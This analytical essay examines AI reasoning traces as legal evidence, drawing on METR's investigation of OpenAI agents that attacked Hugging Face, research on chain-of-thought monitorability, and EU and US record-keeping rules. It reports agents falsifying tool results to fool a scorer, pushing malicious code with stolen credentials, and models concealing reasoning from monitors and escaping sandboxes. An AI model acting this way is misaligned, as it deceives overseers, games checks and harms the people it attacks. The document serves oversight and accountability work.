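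METR states that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where it notes this in the report. One redaction it notes concerns how the research model was trained and used. That is unfortunate, because readers who want to know where the behaviour came from would probably start there.

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so even the company's own researchers couldn't use it. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun events with it. They could read that an agent turned to cheating because its task was impossible, but they couldn't give the same model a possible task to see whether it behaved better.

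### Three visits

The original plan was for one visit of two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and the evidence grew each time.

| Visit | Transcripts | Messages | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then some 200 more | Part of the board, then the full copy late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same set, about 285 | Full copy | Much better understanding, but most of the relevant activity missing from the transcripts |
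| August 15–16 | About 1,300 in total | Full copy | Nearly complete coverage of the agents on the main board |

The first set was limited by how the transcripts were chosen as well as by its size. OpenAI had searched for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. That kind of search may miss anything the company doesn't already know to look for.

The investigators tested how much of the agents' activity the set of transcripts covered by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six, then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

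For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It selected these with a simple search for mentions of the message board in ExploitGym runs from the period. When the investigators repeated their test, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the probable source of six more.

The investigators had two records of the same events, the board and the transcripts. With the transcripts alone, they would have had no easy way to tell that about 70% of the activity was missing. Anyone who receives a selection of reasoning records from a company likewise needs something else to check it against.

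The larger set changed both the investigators' findings and their confidence in them. They could now see who had written and read each message, which let them follow the agents' joint projects from beginning to end. They learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of one project, was the name of an agent that had directed much of the work. They also found that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

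On August 3, the investigators proposed collecting a broader set of data, but said they could proceed without it if the report described what was missing. OpenAI chose to proceed without it, saying that assembling the data would take substantial extra time. On August 12, after the investigators' second draft warned that the transcripts held only a minority of the activity, OpenAI invited them back to examine the broader set. The prospect of the report being published with that warning may have helped change its mind.

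### Gaps in the record

Even the final set had no times for individual actions, only approximate start and end times for each transcript. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them by finding moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and spacing the actions in between evenly. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions so the investigators could check the method, which was quite accurate in most cases. But hundreds of agents were copying from one another, so small errors can change which agent appears to have done something first. METR acknowledges this uncertainty about some of the early attempts at falsification.

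Most transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity. Sometimes an agent's container, the closed software environment it worked in, was reset to an earlier state. The reset erased the latest part of the transcript and of the agent's memory, but not the messages it had posted. One agent later found messages it did not remember sending. Other transcripts stopped too early. METR estimates that its data covered a little over 90% of activity on the main board, and agents also used some other channels.

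A larger loss of evidence happened before the attack. On July 4 the agents' traffic caused an outage in Artifactory, and on July 6 OpenAI replaced it with a fresh installation, which wiped the earlier message board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6. OpenAI was fixing a security problem and had no reason to expect an investigation into Hugging Face. A rule requiring companies to preserve records after a serious incident would not have saved this evidence.

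In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents falsified tool results. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, and the falsification seemed meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. The investigators could not rule out subtler falsification.

In these transcripts, agents had falsified the action log, which might be expected to be more reliable than the reasoning trace. A search found no agents that reasoned about manipulating their traces to fool the scorer, and some agents wrote openly in their traces about testing the fake results. METR isn't sure why agents left the traces alone, but suggests they may have been unconcerned about who would read their reasoning because OpenAI tries not to train on it.

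### The cost of reading

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three investigators could not have read them all in six days. They had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

The model's filters initially interfered with the outside investigators' work on hacking material, as filters had with Hugging Face's. OpenAI removed the filters for the investigators. An investigator without the provider's help would need another model that could do the work and a large budget.

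These figures reflect the size of the incident and are a poor guide to ordinary cases. If the furniture maker could obtain the trace behind its one fraudulent payment, an accountant could probably read it in an afternoon.

A more serious problem was that the investigators relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to read the transcripts. Its agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.

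The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. The model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since the other agents on the board had approved it. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but is not confident it would have noticed a lie.

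The investigators could check an excerpt the model flagged by reading it in context, although even that was often difficult. They had no comparable way to check the passages it did not flag. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from humans depends on the model having detected such attempts, so it is weaker than the finding that agents falsified tool results, which is supported by examples.

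### Was the investigation independent?

METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent for outside investigation of this kind of incident. OpenAI brought the researchers in while its own inquiry was still going on, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and kept adding data when they pointed out gaps. OpenAI did this voluntarily, months before California sued it over the attack, and before reports of European inquiries emerged.

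Critics answer that access on these terms does not amount to an independent investigation, and that other industries would not call it one. OpenAI, the company under investigation, picked the dates, could strike out text, and can decide whether to invite the same people next time. Critics argue that it gets credit for outside scrutiny without having submitted to it. They also object to the small team, the narrow questions and the lack of access to the main model. Some want a law requiring outside investigations after sufficiently serious incidents.

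METR's own account partly supports this criticism. METR says that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that it knew it might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions.

The critics are right to question the investigation's independence. The investigators could see further evidence only with OpenAI's consent, and the excluded subjects included several on which the company had most to lose, such as its safeguards and its handling of the incident. Still, the report is more than publicity. It contains much that embarrasses OpenAI, and the investigators' own test showed how incomplete the company's first selection of evidence was. The report's account of what the agents did and thought in those few days deserves considerable trust,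 but it is much less helpful for judging whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack.

OpenAI's technical report came out on the same day, August 26, and describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. METR did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope, so readers mainly have OpenAI's word for them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. The agreement with METR covered only this incident and does not commit OpenAI to offering the same access after another.

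## How far does the record show why the system acted?

Suppose the furniture maker obtains the readable trace behind its fraudulent payment: "Invoice matches the timber order. Amount is under the limit. Pay." The trace contains nothing about the changed account number or hidden instructions in the invoice.

The company still can't rule out either possible cause. Most of the calculation a model does to produce each token never appears as text. The model can also write at length about its reasoning and leave out the consideration that determined its decision, or give a different one.

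A trace can be useful without being a full account. Researchers distinguish its faithfulness from its monitorability, which *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines as whether a monitor (a person or program that reads the trace) can detect a specified behaviour from it. If an agent writes "pay now, before the clerk checks the account", a monitor can detect the problem even if the trace omits nearly everything else. Investigators are usually looking for a specific behaviour, so monitorability matters more to them than faithfulness. However, the best-known experiments measured faithfulness.

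### Tests with planted hints

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint at the answer, such as the user's own opinion or metadata that gave the answer away. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude's reasoning trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), which applied the same six types of hint to 12 open-weight models. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not necessarily complete.

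Young ran the models 41,832 times on 498 questions, and the hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which the models mentioned the hint in those cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. When the hint was the user's opinion, the rate was only 53.9%, which is worrying for an agent whose job is to do what a user seems to want.

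The more often an agent mentions the things that influence it, the stronger the evidence against an influence when the trace doesn't mention it. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that hidden text in the invoice swayed the agent, and that the agent would never mention such text unless the text had swayed it. If the agent mentions such influences 25% of the time, a trace with no mention lowers the chance only to 43%. If it mentions them 89.9% of the time, a trace with no mention lowers the chance to 9%. Nobody has measured this rate for the furniture maker's agent on invoices, so the investigators wouldn't know which figure to use. An explicit mention would be much stronger evidence than the lack of one, although a model may also mention things that made no difference.

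Readers can disagree about what counts as mentioning a hint. Young compared three ways of classifying the same 10,276 traces and got overall rates of mention that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on the user's opinion, agreement between methods could be barely better than chance. Two experts in a lawsuit might also disagree about what a reasoning record mentions.

The trace was still far more informative than the answer. Using a cruder keyword count, Young found acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. Most customers have only the answer, so they lack the better evidence.

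Planted hints are artificial, but unfaithful reasoning also occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on standard test questions with nothing added. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

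### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The hint tests probably make traces look worse than they would in a complicated case. A model can adopt a suggested answer without writing any steps, so it can leave the hint out of the trace without affecting its answer, but it needs the trace as working memory for a long plan. Korbak and colleagues criticise faithfulness tests for failing to separate what a model has to write from what it merely tends to write. *Learning to Be Monitored* reviews research in which models had more trouble evading a monitor when the task required them to calculate in the trace.

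The attack on Hugging Face involved days of planning, and the agents' traces contained a great deal about their motives. Deciding to pay one invoice is closer to a hint test. Even on a hard task, the model may need to write out only harmless steps and may leave the incriminating ones unwritten. For instance, an agent might have to write out a currency conversion but not its decision to trust the sender.

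Models can also now solve harder problems without writing any working. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested this with mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The models AISI had tested before reached only about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated 8 minutes to an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

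These times measure how hard the problems are for people, and skill at competition mathematics may not carry over to office work. Still, a clerk needs only a few minutes to check an invoice, so a model like Astra might well be able to do the same check without writing down anything relevant to it.

### Does any deployed model reason outside readable text?

All language models do some calculation that never appears as text, and tests of Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, show that this can now include solving a substantial problem. The tests show what Astra can do without a reasoning trace, but in ordinary use it does write one, and it may include things it could have worked out silently.

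Astra's design may be part of the reason. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI used recurrent depth, or looping, in part of the model. A looped model sends its data through the same layers several times before it produces the next token, so it does more computation between one written word and the next. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised more details of the architecture later. OpenAI's reply is better evidence than the original press report, but it doesn't show how much of Astra's reasoning happens in the loops.

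Experiments on smaller models suggest that looping can make concealment easier without making traces useless. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, used ByteDance's Ouro models, which let a researcher change the number of loops. The larger of the two has 48 layers and normally runs through them four times, for an effective depth of 192 layers. The researchers planted a cue in each question and, in some runs, told the model to conceal it. They then scored how well a monitor could detect from the trace that the cue had produced the answer.

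When the number of loops doubled from four to eight, the smaller model's score under instructions to conceal fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. It also fell in engineering, but five of the eight sets of tasks showed no comparable decline. Looped models as a group were not clearly harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Ouro is much smaller than Astra, so these results are only a rough guide to Astra.

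Other unusual designs don't necessarily make a model's reasoning harder to monitor either. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts and refines whole passages instead of writing one token after another. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), it was about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, although it wrote shorter traces.

A ban on looping would not solve the problem either. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after their initial training can also do more without a reasoning trace. Developers want better prediction for its own sake. OpenAI acknowledges that its measures are imperfect but expects traces to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

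A retention duty can't preserve a transcript of this hidden reasoning, because there isn't one. A law could make providers save the model's internal numbers, but there are thousands for each token at each layer, and nobody can yet reliably interpret most of them. Requiring providers to keep the exact version of the model and every token it read and wrote would be cheaper. An investigator could then have the provider run the same tokens through the model to recompute nearly the same numbers, perhaps years later, with better tools for interpreting them. A reasoning summary couldn't replace the original tokens, because different text produces different numbers.

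### What happens when developers train on the trace

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI tested what happens when a developer penalises a model for stating in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. The model worked on programming tasks where it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and it often wrote that it intended to do so. The researchers then had a second model read the traces and lowered the reward whenever it found such an intention. The model under training kept cheating but stated its intention less often, which made the trace a worse record of its behaviour.

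A company that expects a court to read its model's traces has a reason to train them to look clean, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them as evidence. The company could do this without intending to deceive anyone. Its lawyers might object to traces that contain insults, speculation about customers or talk of getting round a rule, and its engineers might add a penalty for such text. Korbak and colleagues feared that publishing traces would create the same pressure. One confidential reading creates less of it, but a company that faces many lawsuits might respond in the same way.

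Developers can also degrade the trace by accident. The same parts of a model often produce both the trace and the answer, so training the answers to look good can change the trace. If a developer uses traces to find and fix flaws in training tasks that let the model cheat, the cheating that remains may be the kind that the traces did not reveal. An investigator would therefore want to know how the developer trained the model, as well as what the model wrote.

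However, a developer that cleans up its traces weakens its own ability to catch a dangerous model. Training can also improve traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. After earlier training had degraded the traces of three models, the method made them easier to monitor. It doesn't reward the model for satisfying a particular monitor, so it avoids the main problem in OpenAI's experiment. But a plausible excuse can also be informative about the output, so a trace that fits the action well may not explain what caused it.

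Instructions can affect a trace without any further training. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. On OpenAI's measure of how well a model controls its chain of thought, its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1%, and Astra, in September, scored 60.9%, according to Forkast. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the model is also less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its trace. Astra sometimes wrote a disproportionately short trace when OpenAI merely told it that a monitor was present, according to its system card (a detailed safety report), quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

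A model that scores high for control is not necessarily good at hiding things. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found that earlier models had trouble following instructions about their reasoning partly because of how they started it. One model began with "Okay" more than 99% of the time, even when its instructions ruled this out. When the researchers blocked its two most common openings, its average compliance rose from 7.8% to 25.4%. The improvement was mostly on instructions to add something or change the style. Leaving information out appeared to be a separate ability, and the one that sometimes went with lower monitorability.

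AISI tested whether models could leave specified content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra encodes hidden reasoning in ordinary text, and thinks the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But many payments and purchases are such tasks.

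The furniture maker should therefore keep its agent's standing instructions. If they bar the model from discussing suppliers' bank details in its reasoning, a trace that doesn't mention the account number is little evidence that the model didn't consider it.

### Comparing the trace with other evidence

Depending on the question, an investigator can compare the trace with the action log, run the model again on the same input, or use interpretability tools to examine the calculations inside the model.

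| Question | Reasoning trace | Action log | Reruns of the same version | Interpretability tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Partial and sometimes wrong | Best source, if it is complete and genuine | Only what it might do again | Little help |
| What was it trying to do? (intent) | Best source when the aim is explicit | Allows an inference from the pattern of actions | Can show whether the behaviour depends on a supposed aim | Possible clues |
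| Did a particular factor make it act? (causation) | Suggests factors to test; silence proves little | Shows what the agent received, and in what order | Best practical test | Could eventually give direct evidence |
| Could the company have expected it? (foreseeability) | Useful if the company had similar traces beforehand | Useful if it contains earlier incidents | Can estimate how often the failure occurs | Useful if earlier tests gave a warning |

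The action log has an advantage over the trace because a transfer of money leaves a record at the bank whatever the model writes about it. But agents can falsify their own logs, as some of OpenAI's did, so an investigator should prefer copies of the log kept on a system the agent couldn't alter.

AISI's tests show how much a monitor can miss when it checks a model's actions but not its reasoning. AISI had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. An investigator who already knows about a loss can examine the log of actions more closely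 than a monitor that has to watch everything, and so should miss less.

A rerun can't recover the original reasoning, but it can test a cause, provided that the investigator runs the model many times and changes one thing. Wang and colleagues use a calculation in their experiments that would suit the furniture maker. Let p₁ be the share of runs in which the agent pays the invoice with the hidden text, and p₀ the share in which it pays the same invoice without that text. The smallest share of the first group's payments that the text must account for is then

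R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If the agent pays in 90 of 100 runs with the text and 5 of 100 without it, R is 0.94. The text would account for at least 94% of the payments in the runs that included it, and the investigator could reasonably conclude that it probably caused the real payment too. If the agent pays in 90 of 100 runs either way, R is zero, and the investigator should look for another cause, perhaps an outdated company rule.

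This test needs the complete prompt, the settings, the original results from each tool and the same version of the model, but it doesn't depend on the model's own account of its reasons. The provider controls access to the model version. If the provider has retired it, as OpenAI did with the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, nobody outside the company can do the test. Reruns also become less reliable as a task gets longer. An agent that takes a different step early may never reach the decision in dispute, so the investigator may have to start each run from a point just before it.

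Investigators can run a similar test on the trace. Young describes earlier research in which experimenters cut a trace short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the model's answer changed. If the furniture maker's agent still pays after someone deletes "Invoice matches the timber order", that sentence probably mattered little. In the earlier research, the answer depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others, so a general figure for the model would not show how much this payment depended on it.

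Interpretability tools could in principle reveal something the model never wrote down. A probe, which is a small program that looks for a pattern in the model's internal numbers, might show that the model had registered the changed account number. That wouldn't prove the change influenced the payment, since a model may register many things it doesn't use. The Frontier Model Forum judged in its brief on traces that interpretability methods did not yet provide as much insight as the trace. These methods also require access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models don't normally give customers.

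The trace adds most to the evidence about intent. In the order for 390 boxes, the words "so no approval needed" made an innocent reason, such as a supplier short of stock, much less likely. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI whose reasoning people can't monitor undermines accountability, and this case supports them. Yet the trace is evidence only about the agent's aim. It doesn't show that anyone at the furniture maker or the provider wanted to avoid the approval rule, and it can't settle whether the law should treat a model's aim as an intention.

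Foreseeability depends on what people knew, or should have found out, before the loss, so the trace from the day of the payment provides little evidence of it. The provider's earlier traces might show that the model had obeyed hidden instructions before, and the furniture maker's might show that the agent often ignored account changes. Reruns can also help. If the agent pays a forged invoice in 40 of 100 runs, a modest test before deployment would probably have exposed the weakness. If it does so only once in 10,000 runs, the company could have tested carefully and still missed it.

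## What do AI laws and prosecutors expect companies to keep?

No AI law in the EU, California or New York expressly requires a company to keep a model's reasoning trace. The laws require event logs, documents about the model and reports of serious incidents, but whether any of these includes the trace is mostly a matter of interpretation. Several of these duties don't apply yet. US federal prosecutors have no retention rule of this kind to enforce either, but since December 3, 2026 they have had instructions to ask whether a company's records can show what its AI did.

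### The EU's logging rules

The EU AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. Most of these are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. The rest are parts of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. An agent that pays a furniture maker's suppliers falls under neither annex, so these rules would not require anyone to log what it does. They would apply if the company used an agent to rank job applicants.

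*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the central rule, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation. Article 12 covers how a company builds the system, while *Article 19* (activeMind.legal) requires providers to keep the logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26* (European Commission) sets the same minimum for deployers.

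A six-month retention period would comfortably cover a loss discovered after 45 days. But both articles apply only to logs under the company's control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, override them. The German data-protection blog datenschutz-notizen treats the six months as a baseline for retention schedules. A company would still need a justification to keep personal data for years.

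The condition about control is awkward to apply to encrypted reasoning. In the Act, the "provider" of a high-risk system is the company that puts it on the market, which may be a small software firm that built a hiring tool on OpenAI's or Anthropic's model. The firm would have to keep the logs, but only the model company could decrypt the reasoning blocks. If the blocks count as logs, the firm could satisfy the six-month rule by storing text it can't read. The Act also requires the firm's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs (Article 13). That requirement is hard to reconcile with a log that only the model company can decrypt, so a regulator who wanted readable traces could start there.

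These requirements are not binding yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards on how to comply.

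### Is a reasoning trace a log?

Article 12 doesn't define an event. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. The list doesn't include how the system arrived at the match, but it suits systems that compare faces and write no reasoning, so it is weak evidence about what an agent's log should contain.

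The purposes of the logs support a broader reading. The logs must record events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, and sometimes such a situation is visible only in the trace, as with the order for 390 boxes. Similarly, an agent that screened job applicants could reject someone for an unlawful reason that appears only in its trace.

Ordinary usage favours the narrower reading. An event usually means something that happened, such as a tool call or an error, and existing logs fit that meaning. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, reports that current approaches typically record inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. It argues that such logs don't satisfy Article 12 for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, poor delegation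 or oversight that nobody exercised. It proposes recording how the person and the system worked together in an "interaction trace", which is different from a reasoning trace. So even a demanding reading of Article 12 can leave out the model's reasoning.

A technical standard could settle the question. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a project on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which covers common capabilities and an information model for recording events. A company could again read "events" as excluding the trace. In the EU, a company that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the law once the Commission has published a reference to that standard in the Official Journal. Until such a standard or official guidance explicitly includes reasoning traces, a company can defend leaving them out of its logs, though one that can read its agent's traces would be wise to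 log them.

### Serious incidents

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate the incident, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

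This last rule would protect an investigator's ability to rerun the system, but it doesn't require the company to stop deleting records. Suppose a provider notices an incident on the day it happens, reports it on the fifteenth day, and the authority takes the full seven days the Act allows for its first measures. If the model company deletes its copies after 30 days, the authority has eight days left to request them. If the provider notices the incident only after 45 days, the copies may be gone before the reporting period starts.

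Article 73 was not formally postponed. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 73 is in chapter nine. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed, so the most natural reading is that it binds nobody until December 2027. The Act also required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025, but the Commission published only a draft for consultation, on September 26 of that year, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025).

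### General-purpose models

The EU rules that matter most to OpenAI and Anthropic today cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, a date the Digital Omnibus did not change.

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can require a model provider to hand over the documentation that the AI Act obliges it to write, and any other information needed to assess whether it complies. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can request access to the model through an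 API or other technical means, including source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these as the first two of three escalating powers.

"Any additional information" is broad enough to include a stored reasoning trace if the Commission needs it to judge compliance. The Commission would rarely need the trace behind an individual customer's fraudulent payment. It might need traces from an attack by hundreds of a provider's own agents, because the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

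Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 requires a provider to keep the trace. Article 91 applies only to the model provider, so under zero data retention it doesn't cover the customer that has the encrypted blocks. Article 92 would let evaluators run the model and perhaps read the new traces, but not recover old ones.

One recording duty in the Act already applies. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The details are in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed but Meta refused to. Signatories agree to keep documentation of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for ten years after release, and information about serious incidents for at least five years.

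An incident report under the code should include a root cause analysis describing the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any failure of the signatory's safeguards. A reasoning trace is an obvious source for this analysis, and a company that relied on one would have a strong reason to keep it with the rest of the file for five years. But under the code, signatories keep relevant information they have gathered, so a company whose traces expired before it began its inquiry would have none to keep.

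The code's provisions on monitoring a model after release explicitly include chains of thought. Signatories are to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chains of thought where these exist, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This covers traces from the evaluators' own tests, but not traces from customers' agents.

The hacking by AI agents in 2026 may be the first real test of these powers. By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to a Euronews report relayed by The Next Web. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open within the month. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over this matter because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before its release.

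The attack on Hugging Face shows why the argument is hard to settle. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing, so the exemption seems to fit. But the others ran on a model that customers could already use. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents were attacking a real company over the internet. But the Act appears to use that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI hadn't planned one.

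If the exemption does apply, the Commission may be unable to demand the traces that METR's investigators read at OpenAI's invitation. That would be unfortunate, because a provider uses its newest and least understood models mostly in internal tests, and a foreign company harmed by one of these models has no contract with the provider that could give it access to the traces.

### California and New York

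California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law counts four things as critical safety incidents:

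- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

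The furniture maker's loss is far below this threshold. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known death or injury and nothing close to the $1 billion in damage that the law associates with catastrophe, so it could qualify only because of the agents' deception. The agents falsified tool results in a test not designed to provoke deception, but it is debatable whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

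A company would often need the trace to decide whether a model was deceiving it or had made an error. But SB 53 doesn't require the company to keep the trace or attach it to the report. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description in plain language and whether the event involved internal use. The law's only express retention rule covers published documents. A developer that redacts its framework or a transparency report, for instance to protect a trade secret, must keep the unredacted information for five years.

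New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, while California normally allows 15 days. The shorter deadline makes it more likely that traces will still exist when the state learns of an incident, but it also gives the company less time to read them before reporting.

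The earlier version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep these records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law and appear to have dropped this requirement. The requirement would have preserved evidence of what a developer could have foreseen, though it would not have covered the work that agents do for customers.

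In both states, the attorney general is largely responsible for enforcement. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general set up a unit in November 2026 to protect residents' safety and privacy from potential harms of AI. Attorneys general can also demand documents under their general investigative powers, as California's did when it subpoenaed OpenAI, so they may obtain traces that neither AI law mentions.

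### The Justice Department's memorandum

Attorney General Todd Blanche's memorandum of December 3, 2026 tells federal prosecutors what to ask about a company's records once they are investigating it, but it doesn't prescribe any records. The Department of Justice (2026) says it covers companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The memo calls AI "Super Intelligence", as an executive order from September now directs federal agencies to do.

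Under a DOJ memo, prosecutors are to evaluate whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI system did and of the human instructions, decisions, warnings and actions surrounding it, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026). The memo's sample questions include whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. Under the memo, prosecutors should also ask whether a choice such as zero data retention was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the company kept other evidence.

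Robinson's example is an agent that changes the price in a supplier contract, emails the other party and books the order overnight, with no employee involved. If prosecutors later suspected a crime, they would want to know who had authorised the agent to negotiate, what it had been told and what it had sent. The company could answer these questions if it had kept its prompts, permissions and action log, even if its provider had stored nothing. It would struggle to answer them if it had relied on the provider's copy and chosen zero retention.

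The reported test covers what the system did, but doesn't expressly cover why. A good action log might therefore satisfy a prosecutor even without a reasoning trace. Where the reason matters, for instance because an employee's hint might have led to the agent's conduct, a readable trace would make the account of that conduct more reliable. A company that has only encrypted reasoning blocks would be sensible to keep them, because deleting them would be harder to defend than never having received them.

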